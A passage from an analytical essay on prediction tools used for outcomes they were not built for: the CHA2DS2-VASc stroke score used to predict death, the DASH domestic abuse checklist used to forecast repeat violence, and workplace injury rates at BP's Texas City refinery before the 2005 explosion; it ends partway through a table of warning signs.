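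Six studies cover a range of these uses. *The CHA2DS2-VASC Score Predicts Mortality in Patients Undergoing Coronary Angiography* (Teodorovich, Gandelman and colleagues, 2023) followed Israeli patients for about six years after an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. *CHA2DS2-VASc score as a mortality predictor in acute heart failure* (Kądzioła, Stępień and colleagues, 2025) followed Polish patients with a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood with each beat.

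Three of the studies concern people who had had a heart attack or unstable angina (together called acute coronary syndrome). Chua, Lo and colleagues (2014), in *Use of CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc Scores to Predict Subsequent Myocardial Infarction*, recruited patients at 39 hospitals in Taiwan. Li, Chang and colleagues (2018) used Taiwanese insurance records for *Assessment of CHA2DS2-VASc score for predicting cardiovascular and cerebrovascular outcomes*. Ma, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Prognostic value of CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for post-discharge outcomes*, studied patients in Beijing who had had blocked arteries reopened with a balloon or stent. Pang, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive value of CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for acute myocardial infarction*, instead looked at heart attacks in people with atrial fibrillation.

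| Study | Patients | New outcome | AUC | AUC of another score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teodorovich and colleagues | 990 | Death | 0.67 | – |
| Kądzioła and colleagues | 261 | Death | 0.63 | 0.70 (MAGGIC, for heart failure) |
| Chua and colleagues | 3,183 | Heart attack, stroke or death | 0.70 | 0.74 (GRACE, for acute coronary syndrome) |
| Li and colleagues | 29,452 | Death | above 0.70 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 915 | Death, stroke, heart attack or repeat procedure | 0.61 | 0.60 (GRACE) |
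| Pang and colleagues | 5,140 | Heart attack | 0.75 | 0.79 (CHADS2) |

These values range from 0.61 to 0.75. For stroke in atrial fibrillation, the studies above found 0.61 and 0.70, so the score seems to predict several other outcomes about as well as the one it was designed for. Some results fall outside these limits. For example, Kądzioła and colleagues cite a study of patients with severe heart attacks in which the AUC for death in hospital was 0.88.

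A combined outcome can hide which events the score predicts. In the study by Chua and colleagues, 10.3% of patients with 2 or more points died within a year, compared with 1.0% of those with fewer. For new heart attacks, the figures were 3.6% and 2.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the study's counts, splitting patients at 2 points gives an AUC of about 0.68 for death and 0.54 for heart attack. Someone who read only the AUC of 0.70 for the combined outcome might wrongly conclude that the score predicts heart attacks in these patients.

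The study by Ma and colleagues had a similar problem. Of the 167 patients who had an event, 148 needed an unplanned repeat procedure on their arteries and only 21 died. Rates of death and heart attack did not differ significantly between patients with low, intermediate and high scores, but with so few deaths the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The best result in the table, an AUC of 0.75, has a different weakness. Pang and colleagues looked back at patients who had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days and worked out what their scores had been before it. The records listed heart failure for 92% of these patients and 40% of the others. A heart attack can cause heart failure, so if doctors made some of those diagnoses after the attack, the AUC is too high.

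### Age as a rival predictor

The score can predict death regardless of its connection with stroke because it counts age and several common chronic diseases, which raise the risk of most bad health outcomes in older people. Teodorovich and colleagues found that age, heart failure, diabetes and high blood pressure were significantly associated with death, but an earlier stroke, which adds two points to the score, was not. Kądzioła and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the score and age.

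The score also seems to measure little that is specific to atrial fibrillation. *Prediction of Thromboembolic Events in Heart Failure Patients in Sinus Rhythm* reports how often clots blocked an artery in Hong Kong patients with heart failure but a regular heartbeat. Their yearly rates were close to those in the ATRIA patients, all of whom had atrial fibrillation.

| Points | Atrial fibrillation (ATRIA), events per 100 person-years | Heart failure with a regular heartbeat (Hong Kong), % per year |
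|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2–3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4–5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 or more | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two groups differed in many ways. The AUC in Hong Kong was only 0.57, possibly because all of these patients had heart failure and so at least 1 point, which made them more alike. Another possible reason is that many patients with high scores may have died of something else before they could have a stroke.

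If age does much of the work, the obvious comparison is with a forecast from age alone. Two of the studies give the figures needed to estimate one. If the ages of those who had the outcome and those who did not both follow a bell curve, the AUC for age is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2}}\right)$$

where *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the average and standard deviation of age among people with the outcome, *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the same for people without it, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

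In the study by Teodorovich and colleagues, the average age was 74.9 (standard deviation 9.7) among patients who died and 65.9 (standard deviation 11.5) among survivors, which gives an AUC of about 0.73 for age alone. The published AUC of 0.67 for the score comes from splitting patients at 4 points, and the death rates at each score imply about 0.70 for the full scale. Age alone would therefore have predicted death at least as well as the score. Kidney function alone was also a good predictor. It was reduced in 73% of those who died and 33% of survivors, which gives an AUC of 0.70 for a single yes/no item.

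The score does better in the other comparison, from the study by Pang and colleagues, where the same calculation gives 0.75 for the score and about 0.68 for age. The extra items probably did improve the prediction, although the doubt about the timing of the heart failure diagnoses applies here too.

### What "independent predictor" means

Papers on new uses of the score often call it an "independent predictor" of the new outcome, meaning that the association remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other variables. What the term means therefore depends on which variables they chose. Teodorovich and colleagues adjusted for atrial fibrillation, kidney function, anaemia and two measures of the heart's condition, and found that patients with 4 or more points still had about twice the hazard of death. They did not adjust for age, and neither did Kądzioła, Chua, Ma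 or Pang and their colleagues in their adjusted analyses of the score.

Leaving age out of the regression avoids a technical problem, because age is part of the score and a regression that includes both has trouble telling their effects apart. But without age, the regression cannot show that the score is a better predictor than age. In the study by Teodorovich and colleagues, the average age was 75 in the high-scoring group and 62 in the low-scoring group. A fairer test would fit one model with age alone and another with age and the score, then compare how well they predict deaths in new patients.

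Calling a score an "independent predictor" is even less informative when the sample is very large, because even weak associations can be statistically significant. Su, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *CHA2DS2-VASc score as an independent outcome predictor*, analysed 62,227 Taiwanese patients who had just had a stroke. Within a year, 12.7% of those with 2 or more points had a heart attack, had another stroke or died, compared with 7.2% of those with fewer. After adjustment for atrial fibrillation and body mass index, the hazard ratio was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 1.76). Chance is very unlikely to explain this result, but the high-scoring group was on average 16 years older. The counts also imply that a split at 2 points has an AUC of only about 0.55 for this outcome. The full scale would do better, but the hazard ratio describes only the split.

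The psychologist Paul Meehl called the tendency of almost everything about people to correlate slightly with almost everything else the "crud factor". These small but real correlations become statistically significant once the sample is large enough. At the usual 5% level, the smallest significant correlation is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people. That is 0.12 for the 261 patients of Kądzioła and colleagues, 0.06 for the 990 of Teodorovich and colleagues, and 0.008 for the 62,227 of Su and colleagues. In the last study, the correlation between a high score and the outcome was about 0.07, roughly nine times the minimum but still very weak. A nonzero association is easy to find for a score made of age and major diseases, and it would be surprising if such a score failed to predict death at all.

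### Purpose-built models and the case for simplicity

Models designed for the new outcome tended to predict it somewhat better. In the study by Chua and colleagues, GRACE, which uses measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and a kidney test, had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for CHA2DS2-VASc, a statistically significant difference. In the study of heart failure, MAGGIC's AUC was 0.07 higher than that of CHA2DS2-VASc, but the study had only 261 patients, so the difference could have been due to chance.

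Ma and colleagues found no such advantage, and report that the stroke score was "not inferior" to GRACE and another specialist score. But all three had AUCs of about 0.6. GRACE estimates the risk of death or a heart attack within six months, while most of the events in this study were repeat procedures. GRACE was therefore also used to predict an outcome it was not designed for, so the study is weak evidence of how the stroke score compares with a good purpose-built model.

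Researchers who defend using CHA2DS2-VASc to predict outcomes other than stroke mostly argue that it is simple. Li and colleagues point out that GRACE requires laboratory results and physical measurements, while a doctor can work out CHA2DS2-VASc from a patient's history. Teodorovich and colleagues tried adding points for kidney failure and atrial fibrillation and found no improvement, so they saw no reason to replace a score that doctors already know.

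This defence is reasonable if the alternative is no estimate, as it may be in a busy clinic without recent blood tests. It is weaker in a hospital, where staff will usually have taken blood from a patient with a suspected heart attack. Age alone is even simpler to use. The stroke score is useful in atrial fibrillation largely because it leads to a particular decision with a known benefit. Teodorovich and colleagues recommend it for "initial screening" for the risk of death after angiography, but they do not test whether giving or withholding any treatment at 4 points helps patients.

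### Recalibrating a score for a new outcome

A hospital that wants to predict death with the score has to replace the stroke risk assigned to each point total with a risk of death. Statisticians can do this in up to four steps, and the later steps need more data.

The first two steps work with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. The general formula for the first two steps is

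$$\text{logit}(\text{new risk}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{old risk})$$

**Shifting the intercept** means keeping *b* at 1 and choosing *a* so that the total number of predicted events matches the number observed. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the new outcome is much rarer and the odds have to fall tenfold, *a* is −2.30. A patient with an old risk of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.0111, so the new risk is 0.0111/1.0111, or 1.1%. Dividing the risk itself by ten would give almost the same answer here, but not for high risks. An old risk of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.1, so the new risk is 9.1%.

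The old predictions may also be too spread out for the new outcome, so that high scorers have less risk than the shifted model predicts and low scorers have more. Rescaling the slope with a *b* below 1 pulls the predictions together. Analysts estimate *a* and *b* together by regressing the new outcome on the logit of the old risk. The last column below uses a *b* of 0.5, with *a* set so that a patient with an old predicted risk of 10% still has a new predicted risk of 1.1%.

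| Old risk | After the odds fall tenfold | After also halving the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 47% | 9.1% |

In each column, the risks still rise from top to bottom. As long as *b* is positive, these two steps don't change how patients rank by risk, so the AUC stays the same. If the stroke score has an AUC of 0.61 for a new outcome, no choice of *a* and positive *b* will raise it. If *b* comes out negative, high scorers have the new outcome less often than low scorers, and the score was ranking patients in the wrong order.

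Refitting the weights keeps the score's items but estimates new points for each, so it can change how patients rank. For predicting death after angiography, an earlier stroke would probably get fewer than its current two points. For predicting heart attacks, the point for women might become a point for men, because Pang and colleagues found that men with atrial fibrillation had 1.65 times the odds of a heart attack after adjustment for other risk factors.

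The stroke score may lack a predictor that matters for the new patients or outcome, and adding it can improve the score. In people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, clots are more common than the score suggests. *Thromboembolism in Patients with Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that adding this diagnosis to CHA2DS2-VASc raised the AUC for clots from 0.71 to 0.77.

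After the third or fourth step, the hospital has in effect built a new model and must test it on new patients, as it would any other model. The new model also lacks most of the simplicity that made the old score attractive.

It is worth finding out why the predictions are wrong before taking any of these steps, because recalibration fits them to the data at hand whatever the cause of the error. Suppose a clinic sees half as many strokes as the score predicts because its doctors give anticoagulants to nearly everyone with a high score. If the clinic lowers the intercept to match, the recalibrated score will make untreated patients look safe, and doctors who rely on it may stop prescribing the drugs that prevented the strokes. If the clinic instead sees few strokes because patients who have one go to another hospital, the original predictions may have been right, in which case recalibration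 will make them worse.

The 2010 test of the score had a gap of this kind. For 31% of the eligible patients, Lip and colleagues did not know whether the patient had had a stroke or other blockage. They did know whether 66 of these patients had survived, and 24% of the 66 had died, compared with 4% of the patients with complete records. Some of those deaths may have been from strokes, so a hospital that recalibrated the score to the complete records alone could have set its predicted risks too low.

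### Harm from models used as published

The best evidence on what happens without recalibration comes from a registry of 1,382 published models for heart and vascular disease, kept by a research centre at Tufts. According to *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a report on the registry, no one had tested 58% of these models on outside data. The Tufts researchers then tested 108 of the models on data from clinical trials, running 158 tests in all.

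The models ranked patients much less well in new data than in their original data. When the new patients resembled the original ones, the median loss was 30% of the AUC's advantage over guessing, which would lower an AUC of 0.80 to 0.71. When the resemblance was weaker, the median loss was 55%, which would lower it to about 0.64. Part of the loss arose because patients in trials tend to be more alike. The predicted risks were also inaccurate, with a typical error of half the average risk. If 10% of patients had the outcome, predictions were typically off by about 5 percentage points.

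To see whether such errors would lead to bad decisions, the researchers used a measure called net benefit. It credits a model for each patient it correctly flags for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each one it flags needlessly:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{n} - \frac{\text{needless flags}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% is in effect willing to treat nine people needlessly for each one who needs it. Suppose a model puts the risk above 10% for 200 of 1,000 patients, but only 15 of them go on to have the event. The net benefit is 0.015 − 0.185/9, or about −0.006. Because this is negative, treating nobody would have been better by the doctor's own standard. The model caused harm because it put this group's risk above 10% when it was 7.5%.

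The researchers calculated net benefit at three treatment thresholds: the average risk in the group, half of it and twice it. The model avoided harm at all three in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%). Shifting the intercept removed the harm at the average risk for every model, but a substantial risk of harm remained at the other two thresholds until the researchers also corrected the slope. This makes sense because shifting the intercept corrects the average prediction, but a doctor who treats only patients with at least twice the average risk needs accurate predictions for high-risk patients.

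The researchers used whatever trial data they could get and set the thresholds as multiples of the average risk, without reference to actual treatments, so their results do not mean that 83% of models harm patients in practice. But they mostly tested models on the outcomes those models were designed to predict. Someone who uses a stroke score to predict death has a further problem, because the published risks are for a different event.

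### The same score in other places and years

Stroke rates at the same score can differ between studies even when the outcome is the same. Among patients with 0 points on the older CHADS2 score, 1.4% had a stroke or other blockage within a year in the study by Lip and colleagues. In ATRIA, the rate was 0.36 per 100 person-years, about a quarter as high. The first figure comes from at most six events, and the two studies may have counted events differently, so the gap could be smaller. The difference still matters for treatment, because a fixed cut-off in points is meant to mark a certain level of risk. If that risk is four times as high in one place as in another, the same cut-off will leave some patients without a drug they need or expose others to bleeding for little benefit.

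The link between stroke and female sex, which adds a point to the score, has changed over time. Studies from the early 2000s suggested that women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men. In a Finnish study covering 2007 to 2018, women had a 20–30% higher rate at the start, but the difference shrank and was no longer significant in the later years. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology relied on expert consensus to recommend CHA2DS2-VA, a version without the sex item.

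*Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions in British health records from 1998 to 2016. Lip, who led the 2010 study, was a co-author. Among 126,428 patients who were not taking anticoagulants, 8,742 had a stroke or other blockage. Both versions had an AUC of 0.69 overall and between 0.62 and 0.71 in individual years. Women had higher stroke rates than men in almost every year, but they were also several years older. When the researchers grouped patients by level of risk, the rates differed between the sexes only in the high-risk group, where the guidelines recommend treatment anyway.

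Under the guidelines that Yoshimura and colleagues describe, doctors should recommend an anticoagulant to men with 2 or more points and women with 3 or more, and should consider one for men with 1 point and women with 2. Women get one point for their sex, but their cut-offs are also one point higher. CHA2DS2-VA, which leaves out the point for sex, therefore gives the same advice if the men's cut-offs are used for everyone.

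Forecasts of other outcomes do not have this protection. Teodorovich and colleagues put the cut-off for a high risk of death at 4 points for both sexes, so a woman with 4 points on the old version falls below it on the new one, where she has 3. The change may improve some forecasts. Li and colleagues found that women who had survived a heart attack had a slightly lower risk of further events than men with the same other risk factors, although the old score gives women an extra point. But a hospital that adopts CHA2DS2-VA will need new death rates for each number of points, which it can get only by following its own patients or going back to the original records.

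## Domestic abuse checklists used to forecast repeat violence

DASH is a list of 27 questions that British police officers, social workers and health staff ask people who report domestic abuse. The answers inform a grade of standard, medium or high risk, which largely decides who gets urgent support. These answers come from a conversation with the victim, often soon after an assault, whereas a doctor can take the items of the stroke score from a patient's records. A high grade is also meant to bring protection, which can prevent the predicted harm and so makes the checklist's accuracy hard to measure.

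### From 27 questions to a grade

Laura Richards, a criminal behavioural psychologist, worked with the charity now called SafeLives to create the *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence (DASH, 2009)* checklist for Britain's chief police officers. Its questions cover the latest incident, the history of the abuse, any children, and the abuser. For example, officers ask whether the victim is very frightened, whether she has tried to separate in the past year, and whether the abuse is happening more often. They also ask whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle her, tries to control everything she does, or has a criminal record.

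The officer then chooses a grade. "High" means there are signs of a risk of serious harm, which could happen at any time. "Medium" means the abuser could cause serious harm but is unlikely to unless something changes, such as the loss of a home or the end of the relationship. "Standard" means current evidence does not point to serious harm. Serious harm means life-threatening or traumatic harm from which recovery is likely to be difficult or impossible. Officers should refer high-risk cases to a Multi-Agency Risk Assessment Conference (MARAC), where the police and other services agree on a plan to protect the victim.

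Richards tells officers to use professional judgement and warns that risk does not depend on the number of "yes" answers alone. But SafeLives, under its earlier name, suggested in 2012 that 14 "yes" answers should normally mean high risk, which turned the checklist into something close to a score. Police forces apply the grades so differently that a high grade can't mean the same level of danger in all of them. Of the 28 forces for which the police inspectorate had figures in 2014, ten graded fewer than 10% of their cases as high risk and three graded more than 80%.

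### Murder, serious violence and a black eye

According to Richards, research on many cases had linked the high-risk factors with "serious violence and murder". *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) adds that the questions also drew on research into repeat violence. So the original outcome included more than homicide, but it was mainly very severe harm.

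Researchers have mostly tested DASH on outcomes milder than severe harm, which is too rare to study easily. Grogger and colleagues counted any reported sexual offence or violence with injury, a category that covers injuries from grazes and black eyes to permanent disability. They considered the most serious category of assault impossible to forecast because it made up only about 1% of their cases. An officer who rightly judges that a woman's life is not in danger may therefore be counted as wrong if her partner later gives her a black eye.

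Predictions of controlling behaviour are even harder to test. DASH has a question about it, but police data mostly record incidents, and a partner who controls someone's money, clothes and friendships may never cause an incident that anyone reports. Neither of the two large studies described below can show whether DASH predicts this kind of abuse.

### How well the grades predict further violence

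*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) examined 41,570 incidents between current or former partners, drawn from the records of a large city police force. Each was the pair's first recorded incident in at least two years. Within a year, 5.6% of the incidents were followed by serious harm to the victim, defined as a violent or sexual crime at least as severe as assault with injury. The harm rates in the third column are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

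| Officer's grade | Share of incidents | Victims seriously harmed within a year | Share of all seriously harmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | about 5% | 67.2% |
| Medium | 20.1% | about 8% | 27.0% |
| High | 3.7% | about 9% | 5.7% |

The risk rises only slightly with the grade. The AUC was 0.544, little better than guessing. Officers had graded 94.3% of the victims who later suffered serious harm as standard or medium risk, partly because they rarely gave a high grade. If they had given the same number of high grades at random, they would have missed 96.3% of these victims. Even with perfect foresight, they would have missed about a third, because they gave fewer high grades than there were such victims.

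Grogger and colleagues found much the same in Greater Manchester, using about 165,000 calls to the police about abuse between current or former partners. Further violence followed within a year in 11.8% of cases. The rate was 15.6% after a high grade and 11.5% after a lower one, and the AUC for high against lower grades was 0.515. Officers had given a lower grade in 88.8% of the cases that led to violence, compared with an expected 91.5% if they had assigned the same number of high grades at random.

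Both research teams then tested whether a computer could make better predictions from the same answers. Turner and colleagues tried eight statistical methods, and a simple regression did about as well as any of them, with an AUC of 0.596. When limited to the number of high grades the officers had given, the regression identified 10.8% of the victims who later suffered serious harm, compared with 8.6% for the officers. In a force of that size, it would correctly grade about 40 more victims a year as high risk, out of roughly 1,800.

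Grogger and colleagues report a much larger reduction in missed cases, but most of it appears to come from flagging more calls. They trained a model to weight a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and the number of missed cases in their test data fell from 1,702 to 634. Their error rates imply that the model flagged about half of all calls, compared with the officers' 8.5%. About 16% of the flagged calls were followed by further violence, the same share as among the cases that officers had graded high. When the researchers limited the model to the officers' share of high grades, its advantage was small. A police force could use such a model to decide which calls are less urgent, but could not give intensive protection to half of the people who call.

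The answers seem to be a large part of the problem. Victims' "no" answers to the question about the abuser's criminal record conflicted with police files 52.1% of the time. In the regression by Turner and colleagues, an unanswered question about sexual abuse was a stronger sign of later harm than a "yes". Officers had recorded "not known" for all 27 questions in 19% of otherwise usable incidents.

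In Manchester, models that used both partners' criminal histories predicted repeat violence better than the DASH checklist did. Adding the DASH answers to these models prevented only about five more missed cases a month. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) also found, in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, that DASH added almost nothing to their own model's predictions.

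### The Danger Assessment

Victims' advocates and police in North America use several similar tools. The Danger Assessment is most clearly built around killings. Campbell, Webster and Glass (2008), in *The Danger Assessment*, tested its risk factors by comparing 310 women killed by their partners in eleven cities with 324 abused women from the same cities.

This design is a practical way to study a rare event, but it limits the use of the results for forecasting repeat assault. The researchers chose a sample in which nearly half of the women had been killed, so the results show which factors are more common before a killing but not how likely a killing is. England and Wales had 108 domestic homicides in the year to March 2024, and police there record over 400,000 domestic abuse incidents a year, or about 3,700 for each homicide. Even if a grade identified incidents where the chance of a killing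 was ten times the average, about 369 out of every 370 incidents given that grade would be false alarms.

The study also compared women who had been killed with women who had been abused. Factors that distinguish these two groups may not distinguish men who assault their partner once from men who do so repeatedly, and the DASH data suggest that they often don't. When Turner and colleagues fitted a regression to partner abuse, the questions about weapons and believable threats to kill dropped out. An attempt to strangle the victim raised the odds of later serious harm by 28%, compared with 57% for a pregnancy or birth in the past 18 months and 63% for a "yes" to the question about the abuser's criminal record.

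Messing and Thaller reviewed tests of five such tools in 2013. *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment*, a conference abstract that covers the same tools, gives these average AUCs:

| Tool | Average AUC | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) | 0.667 | 4 |
| Spousal Assault Risk Assessment | 0.628 | 6 |
| Danger Assessment | 0.618 | 4 |
| Domestic Violence Screening Inventory | 0.582 | 3 |
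| Kingston Screening Instrument for Domestic Violence | 0.537 | 2 |

ODARA, a tool for predicting whether men will assault their wives again, was more accurate on average than the Danger Assessment. This is only weak evidence that a tool works best on the outcome it was built to predict, because the averages come from different studies with different people and different definitions of repeat violence, and they differ by only 0.05. The evidence is clearer that none of the five tools was very accurate, although most did better than the DASH grades.

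### When a high grade prevents the harm

All of these tests compare a grade with what happened afterwards, so effective protection makes a high grade look less accurate than it was.

Suppose officers grade 100 of 1,000 victims as high risk. Without protection, 30 of these 100 would suffer serious harm, as would 45 of the other 900. Now suppose only the high-risk group gets protection, which prevents either two thirds or five sixths of the harm in that group.

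| | No protection | Two thirds prevented | Five sixths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed, of 100 graded high | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmed, of 900 graded lower | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of harmed victims who had a high grade | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The officers' judgement is equally good in all three columns. In the last column, protection has saved 25 people from serious harm, and the grades look no better than guessing. The middle column has an AUC of 0.54, which matches Turner and colleagues' result to two decimal places. An AUC of 0.54 could therefore come from a poor checklist or from a fairly good one followed by very effective help.

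The study's other figures make the second explanation unlikely. Protection can make a correct high grade look wrong, but it can't explain why so many people with lower grades came to harm, since they got much less help. If MARACs and other services had prevented half of the serious harm in the high-risk group, officers would have given a high grade to about 11% of the victims at risk of serious harm, instead of 5.7%. If the services had prevented two thirds, the figure would have been about 15%. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every victim with a high grade would have suffered serious harm without help, officers would have missed 59% of the victims at risk.

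Researchers have also tried to adjust for the effect of protection. When Turner and colleagues added police responses to each incident, such as charges, to their analysis of the grades, the AUC rose only from 0.544 to 0.545. They also cite a smaller study of another police force that included MARAC referrals and found no improvement. This kind of adjustment is not conclusive, because police and other services do most for the people they think are in most danger. A record of their actions therefore indicates danger as well as help, and the two effects can cancel out.

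Grogger and colleagues dropped every case with a high grade and retrained their models on the rest. The links between the answers and later violence stayed much the same, so protection given in high-grade cases had probably not distorted the models much. But this check can't show whether the high grades were right, because it leaves out everyone who received one.

The threshold of 14 "yes" answers could offer a better test in places that apply it strictly. Victims with 13 and 14 "yes" answers should be in about equal danger, but only those with 14 would be referred automatically. If those with 14 came to less harm, researchers could use the difference to estimate how much harm the referral had prevented, at least for people near the threshold. They could then estimate roughly what would have happened to high-risk victims without help.

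Acting on a forecast can also make the forecast look better than it should. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem in medicine. If a model predicts that certain patients will die soon, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped them. When the patients die, the model looks accurate. With DASH, acting on a forecast can make it look worse than it should, because a correct warning may prevent the violence and then count as a false alarm. Accuracy alone can't show whether using the forecast did good in either case. That requires an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

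### A guide for a conversation

Defenders of DASH often reply that it was never meant to forecast anything. Richards states on the form's cover that risk assessment "is not a predictive process" and that there is no accurate way to predict which cases will end in homicide or further assault. In SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), the charity's chief executive, Ellen Miller, says the checklist is a tool to guide a conversation and never a substitute for professional judgement. SafeLives also says it gives different services a common language about risk.

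This is a reasonable defence of the questions. An officer who has to ask about strangulation may learn of something the victim would not have mentioned that calls for action that night, whether or not it predicts an assault next year. Turner and colleagues agree that risk assessment should cover past harm and the victim's safety needs as well as prediction. An AUC gives little information about how well DASH works as a guide. To test that, researchers would need to compare officers who use it with officers who don't, and see whether victims disclose more, officers recognize controlling behaviour more often, and safety plans are better.

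The defence is weaker for the grade. A statement that serious harm "could happen at any time" is a forecast, though a vague one, and services use it to decide who gets scarce help. A woman with a standard grade may get little support because someone has in effect predicted that she will be safe without it. When a grade is used this way, it is fair to ask how often the prediction is right, whatever the form says about its purpose.

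SafeLives also argues that victims are the best judges of the danger they are in. The data on this are hard to interpret. Victims' fear was among the strongest influences on officers' grades, but the questions about it added too little predictive value to be included in Turner and colleagues' regression for partner abuse. In Manchester, victims who were very frightened were more likely than others to suffer violence later, but slightly less likely after accounting for the other answers. Fear may be a poor guide to future violence, but frightened victims may also be more likely to leave, accept help or avoid calling the police again, any of which would reduce the violence that police record.

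### The criticism of 2025 and what followed

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, said that DASH "doesn't work". The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* (2025) reports that she also said services would have to make the best of it until she could replace it with something better, and that the help that follows an assessment matters much more than the score. Families of women murdered after receiving lower risk grades were exploring legal action. Heather Strang, a Cambridge criminologist, told the BBC that DASH had become the main tool for predicting future behaviour although nobody had designed it for that. Miller blamed the failures partly on a lack of updates and partly on how people used the checklist.

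In 2022 the National Police Chiefs' Council decided that forces should move from DASH to DARA, a new questionnaire from the College of Policing. The College was concerned that DASH did not give officers consistent information. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* adds that the College wanted to identify coercive control better. Three years later, 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC were still using DASH. SafeLives points out that DARA is only for the police and does not cover honour-based abuse, so other services could not simply adopt it.

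The Home Office asked SafeLives to gather views on how services assess and respond to risk. The New Statesman (2025) objected that the government had given this work to the charity that built DASH. SafeLives replied that it was running a short exercise to collect evidence, "not a review or rewrite of DASH".

Since then, the government has concentrated on the system around the checklist. The UK Government's action plan of December 2025 promised new guidance on MARACs and on how services should assess risk together, and better training for front-line officers by 2029. It also promised a review of police risk assessments for honour-based abuse, stalking, child victims and abuse in teenage relationships. The government is also placing domestic abuse specialists in police control rooms to review risk assessments and advise officers during emergencies. The Home Office's *Domestic abuse specialists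 embedded in 12 more 999 control rooms* (2026) announced an expansion from five forces to 17. In early reports, police describe faster protection and earlier identification of high-risk cases. Researchers will again have to estimate what would have happened without the protection to find out whether those cases were high risk.

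## Workplace injury rates used as evidence against explosions

The recordable injury rate is the number of work injuries a company has for every 200,000 hours worked. American companies have used it as their main measure of safety for about fifty years. Police can compare DASH grades with later violence in thousands of homes, but a refinery may run for decades without a major explosion, so its managers get little direct evidence about the risk of one. At BP, managers took improving injury rates as a sign that they had this risk under control. In 2004, managers at the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, reported their best injury rate ever. Eight months later, in March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people.

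### What the rate counts

The formula is

$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1.0 means roughly one case a year for every 100 employees. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) traces the definition of "recordable" to American record-keeping rules of 1970. A work injury or illness is recordable if it leads to unconsciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job.

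The injury rate was designed to measure ordinary injuries. It counts past injuries regardless of severity. The American regulator's version leaves out deaths, while BP's counted a death as one injury. On a site where people work 5 million hours a year, a death would add 0.04 to BP's rate, the same as a cut that needed stitches. Near misses are not counted, even those that could have killed a dozen people.

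### The Texas City refinery

The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the American government's investigation of the accident. On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid spilled over into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and filled a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres from the drum.

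The injury rate gave BP's managers no reason to expect the explosion. In March 2004, a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor fell to his death. In July, the refinery's leaders told BP's head of refining and marketing that they had a "best ever" injury rate. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers. Even so, on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

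According to a BP vice president for safety, senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. Government inspectors also relied on injury rates, and the Chemical Safety Board found that the national focus on workplaces with high rates had drawn attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents.

The refinery had other records that pointed to failing equipment and poor maintenance:

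| Warning sign | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 a year in 2002, 607 in 2004 |
| Safety actions completed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 |
| Availability of equipment, compared with other refineries | 79th of 82 in the country |
| Liquid in the tower above the range of its gauge | In over three quarters of start-ups in five years |
| Serious releases of flammable material from the same stack | Eight in earlier years |

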